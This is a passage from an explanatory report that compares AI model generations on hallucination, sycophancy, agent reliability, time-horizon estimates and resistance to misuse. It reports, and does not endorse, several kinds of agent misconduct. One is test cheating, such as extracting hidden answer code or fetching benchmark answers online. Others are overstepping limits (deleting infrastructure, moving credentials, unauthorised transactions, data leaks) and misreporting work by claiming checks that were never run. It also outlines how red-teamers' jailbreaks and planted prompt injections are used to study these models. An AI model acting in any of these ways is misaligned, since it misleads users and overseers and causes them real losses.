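If models fail because they can't open a file, better tools will help, without any new discovery about how models learn. Fan and colleagues consider this kind of error easier to fix. They are less hopeful about niche facts, because new ones appear all the time. Search doesn't always help either. GPT-5.2-thinking did slightly worse on law with search than without it, and Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on programming. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the best system's 30 per cent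 only shows how models performed in late 2025.

In a smaller experiment from the same study, models answered 350 short questions, some about artworks and papers the researchers had made up and others about real but obscure ones. The models tended to abstain when the item did not exist and to hallucinate when it was obscure. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure work leaves a few traces in the training text, so a guess has some chance of being right, and ordinary grading rewards such guesses. A test built only from fictitious items would therefore make the models look more cautious than they are.

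### Testing whether a model admits that it doesn't know

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test called AA-Omniscience to measure what a model knows and what it does when it doesn't know. The models answer factual questions without search or other tools. The current version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions, which the company keeps private (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking*). Artificial Analysis (2026) announced on 27 October that it had removed public questions and those that had become too easy, added new ones, and revised ambiguous or faulty ones.

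The test produces two figures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate leaves the correct answers out. As the Latvian news site behind bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 на вершине рейтинга ИИ* (2026) explains, it is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to answer fully correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

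GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had the highest accuracy of any model then tested, 57 per cent, and a hallucination rate of 86 per cent, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently and costs 20 percent more*. The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it is a percentage of the questions the model failed to answer correctly, not of all questions. GPT-5.5 failed to answer 43 questions in 100 correctly. It gave wrong answers to about 37 of those and abstained or was partly right on the other six.

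Other models abstained more readily, with hallucination rates of 50 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. A month earlier, Grok 4.20 had set a record low of 22 per cent, although The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reports that it was well behind the leading models in overall ability. GPT-5.5 scored 14 points higher than GPT-5.4 on the benchmark as a whole, mostly because it answered more questions correctly, and its hallucination rate improved only modestly. All these results come from an older, 6,000-question version of the test. Version 1.1 removed easy questions, which tends to lower accuracy, so a lower score on it would not show that a model had become worse.

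The hallucination rate can rise even when a new model gives fewer wrong answers, because the rate counts only the questions that the model did not answer correctly. Suppose an old model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and abstains on 30. Its hallucination rate is 30 out of 60, or 50 per cent. If its successor gets 60 right and 25 wrong and abstains on 15, users receive five fewer wrong answers, but the rate rises to 25 out of 40, or 62.5 per cent. Neither accuracy nor the hallucination rate alone is enough to judge whether a new model is more dependable.

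Artificial Analysis now counts the two figures separately in its overall index of model ability, giving accuracy a weight of 10 per cent and the avoidance of hallucination 5 per cent. Even though accuracy has twice the weight, the index can favour a cautious model over one that guesses. In the earlier example, where two models each know 60 answers in 100, ordinary grading put the guesser ahead by 70 to 60. Under the index's weights, the cautious model earns 11 of the 15 available points and the guesser 7. This part of the index therefore gives developers who want a higher score a reason to teach their models to abstain.

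### Why rates from different tests don't compare

GPT-5.5's hallucination rate is 86 per cent on AA-Omniscience but much lower on another test. *HalluWorld* (2026), which compares a model's statements with a reference world whose facts are known, gives it a rate of 17.1 per cent even on the test's hardest settings. Fan and colleagues mention a wider gap for the GPT-5 family. Its rate can be as low as about 1 per cent on LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented topics, while GPT-5 itself had a rate of 71.8 per cent on HalluHard.

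These results are compatible because the percentages are shares of different things. HalluHard's figure is a share of claims in three fields and of whole answers in the fourth, while AA-Omniscience's is a share of the questions the model failed to answer correctly. The tests also define hallucination differently. A true claim with a bad citation counts against a model in HalluHard but would be a correct answer in AA-Omniscience, which doesn't require citations.

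Designers also choose how hard to make a test. Most want questions that current models get wrong, since a test that every model passes can't be used to compare them. GPT-5-thinking with search reached 95.1 per cent on SimpleQA, an older set of short factual questions. About 3 per cent of SimpleQA's reference answers are probably wrong, so there was little room left to measure improvement. HalluHard then tested models on obscure facts and in long conversations. Because HalluHard is harder, comparing GPT-5-thinking's roughly 5 per cent error rate on SimpleQA with a later model's 50 per cent on HalluHard doesn't show that models got worse.

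The same model can get different results on a single test. The research organisation Epoch AI found that one model's score on a set of difficult science questions ranged from 74 to 80 per cent depending on the configuration, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. The company that hosts the model can make a much bigger difference. GLM-4.6 scored around 80 per cent through some hosts and below 40 per cent through others, because of faults such as truncated answers and wrongly transmitted settings. Customers of the poorer hosts would have had a much less reliable product under the same name.

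Answer keys go out of date too. A key from early 2023 may still list China as the country with the most people, so a model that correctly answers India would be marked wrong. The fairest comparison therefore uses the same version of a test, the same grader and the same settings for the old and new models. It can show that one model does better than another on those questions, but not how often a model hallucinates in general, because any such rate depends on the questions chosen and how hallucination is defined.

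### Flattery across three generations of Gemini

Comparisons of models on the same test don't always show steady progress. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) tested sycophancy in eight versions of Google's Gemini from three generations. He wrote 350 prompts designed to elicit sycophancy, for example by demanding praise, claiming authority for a false statement or asking for approval of something the user had done wrong. A language model scored 8,830 responses on a scale from 1 (neutral or appropriately critical) to 5 (enthusiastic agreement).

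Without special instructions, Gemini's average sycophancy rose from 1.90 in the 2.0 generation to 2.64 in the 2.5 generation, then fell. Across all conditions in the experiment, the best 3.0 model averaged 1.42, about the same as the 1.43 of the best 2.0 model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, even though Gemini had become more capable in the meantime.

Models were worst at resisting prompts that demanded praise, with an average score of 3.27, compared with 1.72 for requests to help with something unethical. This fits the results of Queen and Zou, who classed abandoning correct answers as expired but found that praise for the user's preferences had grown. Developers seem to have had more success getting models to defend facts than to give unwelcome opinions, which users often don't reward. Even the success on facts is partial, since all 15 models in the UNESCO-backed research on climate claims eventually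 gave way.

A short instruction to put truth before agreement reduced the average from 2.21 to 1.16. This change was larger than the difference between the generations, so a company building a product on Gemini may influence its sycophancy more by adding a few lines of instructions than by waiting for the next model. A more elaborate instruction, which made the model check the user's claims in several steps, lowered the average less, to 1.42.

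Keough, an independent researcher, acknowledges the weaknesses of his study. The main grader was Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, which was also one of the models tested and received the best score. He found no sign that it favoured its own generation, and a grader from another company, DeepSeek, was on average more lenient. But he did not record which model graded each response, so he can't rule out that a different one graded some of them. The five people who checked a sample of the scores included Keough and three members of one family. The rise in the 2.5 generation is large enough that even considerable grading error would not erase it. The tie between the best old and new models is less certain because it depends on the score that Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview gave itself.

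### Small gains on conversations and engineering documents

Some weaknesses have improved too slowly to make much difference to users. Philippe Laban and his team had shown that models do worse when a user reveals a task over several messages instead of stating it all at once. When they repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onwards, the performance loss had shrunk only from 39 to 33 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Python programming improved more, with some models losing only 10 to 20 per cent. Real users change their minds, but the simulated users in the test never did, so losses in practice may be greater.

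A newer model can even be worse at specialist work. In *Two Truths and A Lie?*, Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, five generations each from OpenAI and Anthropic, to check engineering requirements, the written statements of what a system such as a spacecraft part must do. An error in these requirements can cost many times more to correct once the system is built. The researchers ran the checks 100 times and compared the results with experts' judgement.

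The best Anthropic model found a median of 47 per cent of the problems the experts had identified, and wrongly flagged 11 per cent of the points they considered sound. Neither model family improved steadily from one generation to the next. Changing the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary made only a modest difference, which suggests that the errors reflect the models' limitations and not just chance variation between runs.

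The models nearly always missed requirements that were unnecessary or incorrect. Detecting these takes knowledge of the system and its purpose as well as careful reading. One of the two sets of requirements contained just 13 statements, so a few changed verdicts could alter how the model generations rank. The low detection rate is harder to attribute to chance. An engineer who replaced human review with the best Anthropic model would typically miss about half of the known problems.

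## Repeated tests of agents that carry out tasks

A test that runs each task once can't show whether an agent would succeed a second time, so researchers have begun to run agents on the same tasks several times and vary the wording of the instructions. Their results show some progress, but little in predicting which tasks an agent will get wrong, which matters to anyone who wants to leave one unsupervised.

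### Fifteen models, five runs each

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic dating from March 2024 to May 2026. They used two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that an agent answers by searching the web, reading files or running code. People typically get more than 90 per cent of them right. The second comes from τ-bench, in which the agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer and succeeds if the booking database ends up in the correct state. The team used only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

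Each model attempted each task five times under identical conditions. Where possible, the researchers switched off the setting that makes a model choose its words partly at random, though tiny rounding differences and the load on the servers can still change an answer. In further runs, they reworded the instructions with typos and abbreviations, gave tools a 20 per cent chance of failing, and renamed or reformatted the data. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was and had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, check the record of the agent's actions for broken rules.

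| Dimension | What the researchers measured | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same result, follow similar steps and cost about the same | Little improvement |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Already near the maximum for failures and formats; modest gains for rewording |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, and whether it is higher when the agent succeeds | A better match with the success rate, but little progress in telling successes from failures |
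| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the consequences are | Fewer broken rules |

### Two agents with the same accuracy

The most important part of consistency is whether an agent gets the same result each time. If p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task, then

outcome consistency = the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time.

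Two agents can both be 80 per cent accurate but differ in consistency. A steady agent always solves the same 80 tasks in 100 and always fails the other 20, so its outcome consistency is 1 and it solves 80 per cent of the tasks five times out of five. An erratic agent has an 80 per cent chance of success on every task, so its outcome consistency is (1.6 − 1)², or 0.36, and it solves only about 33 per cent of the tasks five times out of five (0.8⁵ = 0.328). As in the earlier airline example, someone would have to check all of the erratic agent's work.

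Five runs per task are too few to measure consistency precisely. The erratic agent would succeed in all five runs on about a third of its tasks by luck, scoring a perfect 1 on each. Its measured consistency would average about 0.49 instead of 0.36. The scores are still useful for comparing models that had the same number of runs, but they overstate the consistency of erratic agents.

An earlier draft of the study had the opposite fault, because its formula scored a task zero unless all five results were the same, according to the team's results page, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Four people independently pointed out the mistake, and the published version uses the corrected formula.

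Outcome consistency can be high whether an agent usually fails or usually succeeds, so it means little without accuracy. On the tracker, the least accurate agent succeeded 16.7 per cent of the time but had an outcome consistency of 0.80, the fifth highest of the 15. An agent that succeeded about half the time had the lowest, 0.55. The four most accurate agents also had the four highest scores, between 0.81 and 0.87. This is a reason for some optimism, although Rabanser and colleagues found that the latest models did not reliably improve on both sets of tasks.

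Agents also tended to take the same kinds of actions in a different order each time they repeated a task, which makes their work harder to audit. The computing power they used varied widely between runs of the same task, especially on GAIA, so a company can't easily predict what it will pay.

### Newer models repeat their successes more often

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, used a different measure and reached a more favourable conclusion. It compared three successive models each from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five tests covering software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. It also included results from hacking exercises given to a partly different group of ten models.

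They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two of five runs, and measured reliability as the share of runs on those tasks that succeeded. By this measure, newer models were more reliable on five of the six tests. The exception was HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, where they found no clear overall gain. The gains on the hacking, mathematics and command-line tasks were largest on the harder problems.

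The institute's measure goes up whenever a model solves a reachable task more often, while Princeton's goes up only when the results become more uniform. If a model's success rate on a task rises from 40 to 60 per cent, the institute's measure rises by 20 percentage points, but Princeton's stays at 0.04. If a model used to fail a task every time and now solves it half the time, its outcome consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0, although most users would prefer the new model. Both measures score a steady agent higher than an erratic one, but a new model can improve on one measure without improving on the other.

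The institute also gave its models more help than most users would. A model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was correct. In half of the runs on the five main tests, the model learned whether each answer was right. Submitting more than one answer raised the share of successful runs by 6 to 17 percentage points, with the smallest gain on the mathematics test and the largest on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. For the runs without this feedback, McFadyen and colleagues also counted only the first or last answer, which lowered the success rate on most tests. It fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

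Newer models improved on five of the six tests. The gain was largest in mathematics, but that test had only 12 problems, and newer models may have seen some of them in training. Still, the results are good evidence that newer models repeat their successes more often, at least when they have plenty of time and several attempts. Those conditions are closer to the work of a coding agent that can run a program's tests and try again than to that of a customer-service agent, whose first refund is usually final.

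### Rewording a request

A dependable agent should handle a request whether it is worded carefully or hurriedly. Rabanser and colleagues measured this by dividing an agent's accuracy on reworded instructions by its accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. Scores on Princeton's tracker range from 0.76 to 0.96. An agent that scores 0.76 succeeds about a quarter less often when its instructions are reworded to read like a message typed on a phone.

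Most agents coped better with broken tools than with informal wording. Rewording reduced the leading models' accuracy only slightly on the airline tasks, but several lost much more on GAIA. The researchers think small misunderstandings do less harm in the airline system because it allows only a few valid actions. On the open web, a slightly different reading of a question can lead an agent to run an entirely different search.

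*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could follow many versions of a request. It used 541 instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count, and ten related versions of each. GPT-5 followed 95.9 per cent of the original instructions. When it had to pass all ten versions, its score fell to about 78 per cent, a relative drop of 18.3 per cent.

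Passing all ten versions of an instruction is harder than passing one, even if the wording makes no difference, so the results don't show that slight rewording makes GPT-5 fail 18 per cent more often. A model with an independent 95.9 per cent chance of passing each version would pass all ten only about 66 per cent of the time. GPT-5 did better than that, which suggests that its failures were concentrated in certain instructions. Some versions also changed the task. For example, a request for at least 400 words became a request for around 450, which is harder because the answer can be too long as well as too short.

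Comparing generations is more informative. A late-2023 version of GPT-3.5 lost 54.7 per cent under the same rule, three times as much as GPT-5. Part of the improvement comes from higher accuracy, since a model that rarely fails is more likely to pass ten times in a row. Users benefit whatever the reason, but Dong and colleagues tested single answers, not agents that use tools over many steps.

### Knowing which tasks will fail

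An agent that completes 80 per cent of its tasks correctly and reports 80 per cent confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user find the 20 per cent it got wrong. To help, the agent must report higher confidence on the tasks it completes correctly than on the ones it fails. Researchers call this ability discrimination.

Rabanser and colleagues measured discrimination as the chance that an agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5. The agents on the tracker scored between 0.54 and 0.75, and the most accurate agent, which succeeded 80 per cent of the time, scored lowest. A company using that agent could not save much labour by checking only its low-confidence tasks.

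Calibration has improved most clearly in Claude models. Discrimination has generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where it has worsened in some of the most recent models. Even on the airline tasks, the practical benefit is small, because most models' confidence was no better than chance at identifying which work to trust. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

These results come from asking the agent to rate its own work. Developers can also look for signs of uncertainty inside a model or train a second model to predict failures, and either method might work better. The Princeton team chose self-assessment because it is the only practical method for most customers, who can't inspect a commercial model's internals.

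### Rule-breaking on the airline tasks

Newer agents break fewer of the airline's rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity before opening an account. Wrong charges and refunds are still the most common violations. Most violations were of low or moderate severity, but a single disclosure of someone's private data could do more harm than many small billing errors.

The safety score is one minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity of violations, so rare violations hardly affect it. The most accurate agent on the tracker broke a rule in about 1 per cent of tasks, yet its safety score rounds to a perfect 1.00. At that rate, an airline that handled 10,000 requests a day would have about 100 violations a day. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with the other dimensions would hide rare but serious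 failures.

### How flat the reliability trend is

The overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness. It ranges from 0.69 to 0.87 on the tracker, while accuracy ranges from 16.7 to 80 per cent. Rabanser and colleagues describe the slow rise in reliability as an industry-wide plateau. The four newest models, which they added for the final version, fit this description. All were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

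The score has stayed fairly flat partly because of its design. An agent that nearly always fails can still score highly for consistency, so even the worst agent scores 0.69. Most agents already cope well with tool failures and changed formats, which leaves little room for robustness to improve. A rise of 0.1 in this score may therefore represent more progress than a rise of ten percentage points in accuracy. The separate results are better evidence. The most worrying of these is the lack of progress in discrimination on GAIA, because the scores are far below the maximum.

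The team also had to repair its tests. In the original setup, agents could open a file that contained the GAIA answers, learn the name of the test from file paths, and find copies of the answers online. They often went straight to a website that hosted the answers. The team blocked all three routes before producing the final results. It also fixed faults that had made some tasks impossible, including every task with an Excel spreadsheet.

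Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge other limitations. Their two sets of tasks cover only a small part of what agents do, and their choice of measures is partly subjective. GPT-4o may have made mistakes when it judged safety. Switching off random variation may have made agents look more consistent than they would be in products that use it. They also ran each set of tasks with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. Commercial agents such as Claude Code have their own scaffolds, which the team plans to test. Until then, the study is better evidence about models than about commercial agents.

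### Whether capability makes reliability research redundant

Making models more capable may not remove the need for research on reliability, because until agents are perfect, two that are equally accurate can differ greatly in how safe they are to use. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent and can be fully confident every time without being wrong. But they argue that current agents are far from perfect and that researchers keep designing harder tests as agents improve.

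Very high accuracy guarantees high outcome consistency. For a given accuracy, an agent's consistency is lowest when its chance of success is the same on every task. The formula puts this minimum at 0.36 for 80 per cent accuracy, 0.81 for 95 per cent and 0.96 for 99 per cent. But accuracy on a test does not guarantee that an agent will succeed when requests are worded differently, and an agent with 99 per cent accuracy still fails 100 tasks in 10,000.

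How much consistency matters depends on the job. A programmer who reviews an assistant's suggestions can tolerate inconsistency, and someone who wants fresh ideas may prefer it. An agent that issues refunds without supervision needs to be much more dependable. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies require a minimum level of consistency and safety before they move an agent from a supervised trial to regular use.

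### The gap between METR's two time horizons

METR's time horizons also show how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to reach a higher success rate. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR runs each model about eight times on each task and fits a curve that predicts success from the time the task takes a person. Each horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a given success rate.

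On its older set of tasks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate, almost 11 times the 27 minutes it estimated at 80 per cent. If the failure rate stayed constant throughout a task, the 80 per cent horizon would be about 1 hour 33 minutes. Even Ord's later estimate of a falling rate would put it at about 43 minutes.

METR's curve averages over many tasks, so the gap between Opus 4.5's two horizons can come from differences between tasks, as Zhao argued, as well as from inconsistency on a single task. The two horizons alone aren't enough to separate these causes, so they don't show that Opus 4.5 fails one time in five when it repeats a 27-minute task.

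Measurement error widens the gap further. METR does not know exactly how long each task takes a person. If it lists some ten-minute tasks as half-hour tasks, and some half-hour tasks as ten-minute tasks, success appears to decline more gradually as tasks get longer, and it falls below 80 per cent at a shorter task length. METR (2026) expects such errors to lower 80 per cent horizons and, for the most capable models, to raise 50 per cent horizons. One rough estimate is that correcting the errors would cut the leading models' 50 per cent horizons by about 30 per cent, but METR cannot rule out a cut of any size from zero to 60 per cent.

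Growth in the 80 per cent horizon is also hard to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with length. Within the range, a small improvement in success can produce a large increase in the 80 per cent horizon. Opus 4.5's horizon of 27 minutes is near the top of the range, so later gains may look smaller even if models improve just as fast. Fithian concludes that raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

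### Why the newest horizons are so uncertain

Long tasks are expensive to create and to time, and METR has few of them. When a model can do most of the tasks in the set, its 50 per cent horizon depends on a handful of the longest, and on how accurately METR knows their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post by a pseudonymous analyst (ErnestScribbler, 2026), estimates that a consistent error in task lengths, as large as the usual difference between people's completion times, would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A five-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about two hours to more than eleven. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more trustworthy than the figure for any one model.

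The estimates also depend on which tasks are used. When METR (2026) moved to its current set, Time Horizon 1.1, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error. But about 15 per cent of the tasks are public, and removing them cuts the 50 per cent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40 per cent. METR found that removing them also lowers the 80 per cent horizon for most recent models.

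Cheating can affect the estimates even more. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of doing the task. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run with the same standard scaffold. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the 50 per cent horizon in three ways:

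| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest figure is about level with Claude Opus 4.6's, while the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. METR considers none of these figures robust. When the model cheats on an attempt, the result doesn't show whether it could have done the work honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, and counting it as a success probably overstates it. Leaving out such attempts removes the evidence from several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

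The usual rule makes the most sense for a customer, because someone who asks an agent to fix a program has no use for code that only tricks the tests. METR believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so the figure under that rule may not apply in other settings. OpenAI had to approve the published evaluation, though METR states that it did not change any conclusions as a result.

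METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". In one new task, models designed tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

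Tasks like these can't be checked automatically, so it is harder to train and test models on them. A long time horizon on software tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent will be dependable at work that calls for judgement. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80 per cent horizon on OpenAI's own work has grown far more slowly than projections from METR's chart suggest.

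## Tests of resistance to misuse and of harmful conduct

An agent that helps a criminal or exceeds its authority can do far more damage than one that only wastes time and money by failing at its task. Developers and outside testers try to provoke such behaviour before a model's release. They have found that the best-defended recent models resist attackers better than their predecessors did. Test results conflict on how agents behave when nobody is attacking them, partly because the models often detect that they are being tested.

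### How testers look for unsafe behaviour

Specialists called red-teamers pose as attackers and try to get help that a model should refuse, for example with biological weapons. In prompt injection trials, testers give an agent an ordinary task that involves reading a message with planted instructions, and count how often the agent follows them. In simulated workplaces, they give an agent invented accounts, messages and customers, and check whether it spends money without permission or claims to have finished work it never did. Automated audits use other language models to play the user, imitate the agent's tools and judge what the agent does, so testers can run thousands of trials.

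A model's measured failure rate depends on whether testers leave the provider's filters on. Many of the tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a model released in September 2026, leave out the safeguards that customers get. Such tests measure what training has achieved, but they probably overstate how often the finished product fails.

Developers also build tests from requests that defeated their earlier models, which favours the new model. Suppose two models are equally safe, and each fails on its own random tenth of all requests. If the developer tests both on the requests that the old model failed, the old model will score zero and the new one about 90 per cent. OpenAI generated its fixed set of jailbreaks to defeat earlier GPT models, and acknowledges that those models' low scores on it are unsurprising. Half of the jailbreaks came from an attacking program that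 OpenAI had not used to train Astra. This helps to show whether Astra's resistance extends to unfamiliar attacks, but the comparison with older models is still unfair.

### How long experts need to defeat the safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures protection by the effort an expert needs to break it. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. Red-teamers searched each for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests. They broke the older system in about 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. Breaking the newer one required a new method and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as much effort.

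Safeguards that take AISI's experts seven hours to break would stop many people, but not a determined group with the right skills. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. Still, both attacks eventually worked, and by then AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. The two systems are anonymous and may come from different companies, so the comparison does not show that any one developer's safeguards improved 40-fold.

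Both tests also concerned biological misuse, one of the best-defended subjects. AISI often found it much easier to get the same system to give forbidden help on other subjects. Basic jailbreaks that anyone can find worked on some recent systems. Open-weight models, which people can download and alter, were especially hard to protect. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort each company put into its defences.

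The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also found large differences between companies. Seven outside experts graded nine developers for the institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For risk assessment, which includes testing for dangerous abilities, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−, while Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades reflect companies' practices and disclosures, not how often their models do harm. They are still a reason not to assume that progress at OpenAI extends to the whole industry.

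The number of hours an expert needs to break a safeguard may also become a less useful measure as attackers automate their work. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A safeguard that takes an expert a day to break offers less protection once a program can search for jailbreaks.

### Fewer prompt injections succeed

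In OpenAI's tests, Astra resisted prompt injection much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model of June 2026. An automated attacker called GPT-Red hid instructions in outside material that the agents had to read. Sol resisted 96.23 per cent of these attacks and Astra 99.79 per cent, so the failure rate fell by a factor of about 18.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attack, found a smaller improvement. It used 1,810 attacks from contests it had held earlier in 2026, which involved coding, computer use and other tools. With 15 attempts at each scenario, an attacker had an estimated 27.0 per cent chance of succeeding at least once against Sol and 8.5 per cent against Astra. These attacks are fairer to Sol than a set built to defeat it, because they predate the release of both models. However, Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards switched on, and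 if Sol ran without them, part of the gap comes from the safeguards.

Repeated attempts matter because an attacker needs to succeed only once. If each attempt against Astra had an independent 0.21 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 19 per cent in 100 attempts and 88 per cent in 1,000. Against Sol, it would be 98 per cent in 100 attempts. Astra's improvement would therefore hinder an attacker who can try only a few times much more than one who can keep trying.

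Real attempts are not independent, which can increase the risk. An attacker who finds one hidden message that works can send it to thousands of people before the provider blocks it. Gray Swan's 8.5 per cent is also an average over scenarios. The model could be modestly vulnerable in every scenario, or it could fail almost always in a few and never in the rest. In the second case, an attacker would concentrate on those few. OpenAI's jailbreak tests over several messages come closer to measuring the worst case, because the model passes only if it withstands every attempt the attacker makes. Astra also improved on its predecessors in these tests.

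Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, hardly ever work on these models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that Sol fails against about 0.05 per cent of them, and OpenAI reports that Astra resists 99.99 per cent of them. The TechRepublic article reports higher failure rates for Sol when attacks arrive through tools and outside content, so a person chatting with the model is much better protected than one who lets it read email.

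One older series of test results ended before it could show whether a weakness had gone away. NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, reports that Sol scored a perfect 1.000 against injections through connectors, which link a model to other services, but 0.910 against those through function calls, which agents use to operate software. OpenAI said it dropped both tests from Astra's system card because recent models had saturated them, but Sol's score of 0.910 left room to improve. The newer tests cover similar attacks, but their results can't extend the old series.

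### What an attacker gains from a successful bypass

Stronger safeguards may not reduce harm if the model has also become more dangerous. If attackers bypass the safeguards a tenth as often but do ten times as much damage each time, the expected harm is unchanged.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test of what OpenAI's models can do with their safeguards disabled. AISI built a simulated company network with modern defences and did not plant a way in. Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, gained control of the target systems in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. A typical successful run cost $429 with Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

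AISI ran the test with no human defenders watching the network and some Windows protections turned off, and it found that a configuration error had given the models a better starting position than intended. The test therefore does not show that Astra could break into a well-defended company, but it does show that jailbreaking Astra could be much more useful to a hacker than jailbreaking Sol. Comparing only their bypass rates would therefore overstate the gain in safety.

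### Agents that exceed their authority

Agents can also do harm without an attacker. NeuralTrust reports that Sol took unauthorised actions more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. These included deleting infrastructure, moving credentials and making up results. OpenAI attributed the increase to Sol's greater persistence. Persistence helps an agent finish a hard task, but it can also lead it to bypass a deliberate barrier.

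OpenAI tested whether Astra had the same fault by giving it work in simulated email, messaging, project management and sales software. The instructions were ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but every task had a safe solution. OpenAI ran the tests with and without the confirmation policy that users get by default, a set of instructions on when the agent must ask before acting. The table gives the rates of harmful outcomes in per cent.

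| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any harmful outcome | 18.8 | 3.4 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0 | 6.8 | 7.4 | 4.3 |
| Leak of data | 14.1 | 4.3 | 8.8 | 4.5 |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9 | 1.7 | 8.4 | 1.4 |
| Destructive action | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Astra's overall rate is less than a fifth of Sol's without the policy but more than a third of Sol's with it, and this smaller gain is the one customers are likely to notice. The policy alone more than halved Sol's rate, much as a short instruction reduced Gemini's sycophancy in Keough's experiment. It made little difference to Astra, whose rate of data leaks was about the same with or without it.

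Using Sol as the baseline also makes Astra's improvement look larger. GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper model from the same generation as Sol, had an overall rate of 13.5 per cent without the policy, compared with Sol's 18.8 per cent. OpenAI did not include GPT-5.5 in this comparison. Sol overstepped more often than GPT-5.5, so part of the improvement from Sol to Astra may only reverse that increase.

Astra also misled users less often than Sol. On coding tasks that OpenAI chose because they tend to elicit dishonesty, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra, for example by reporting checks it had never run. When a search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions against deception that its products include.

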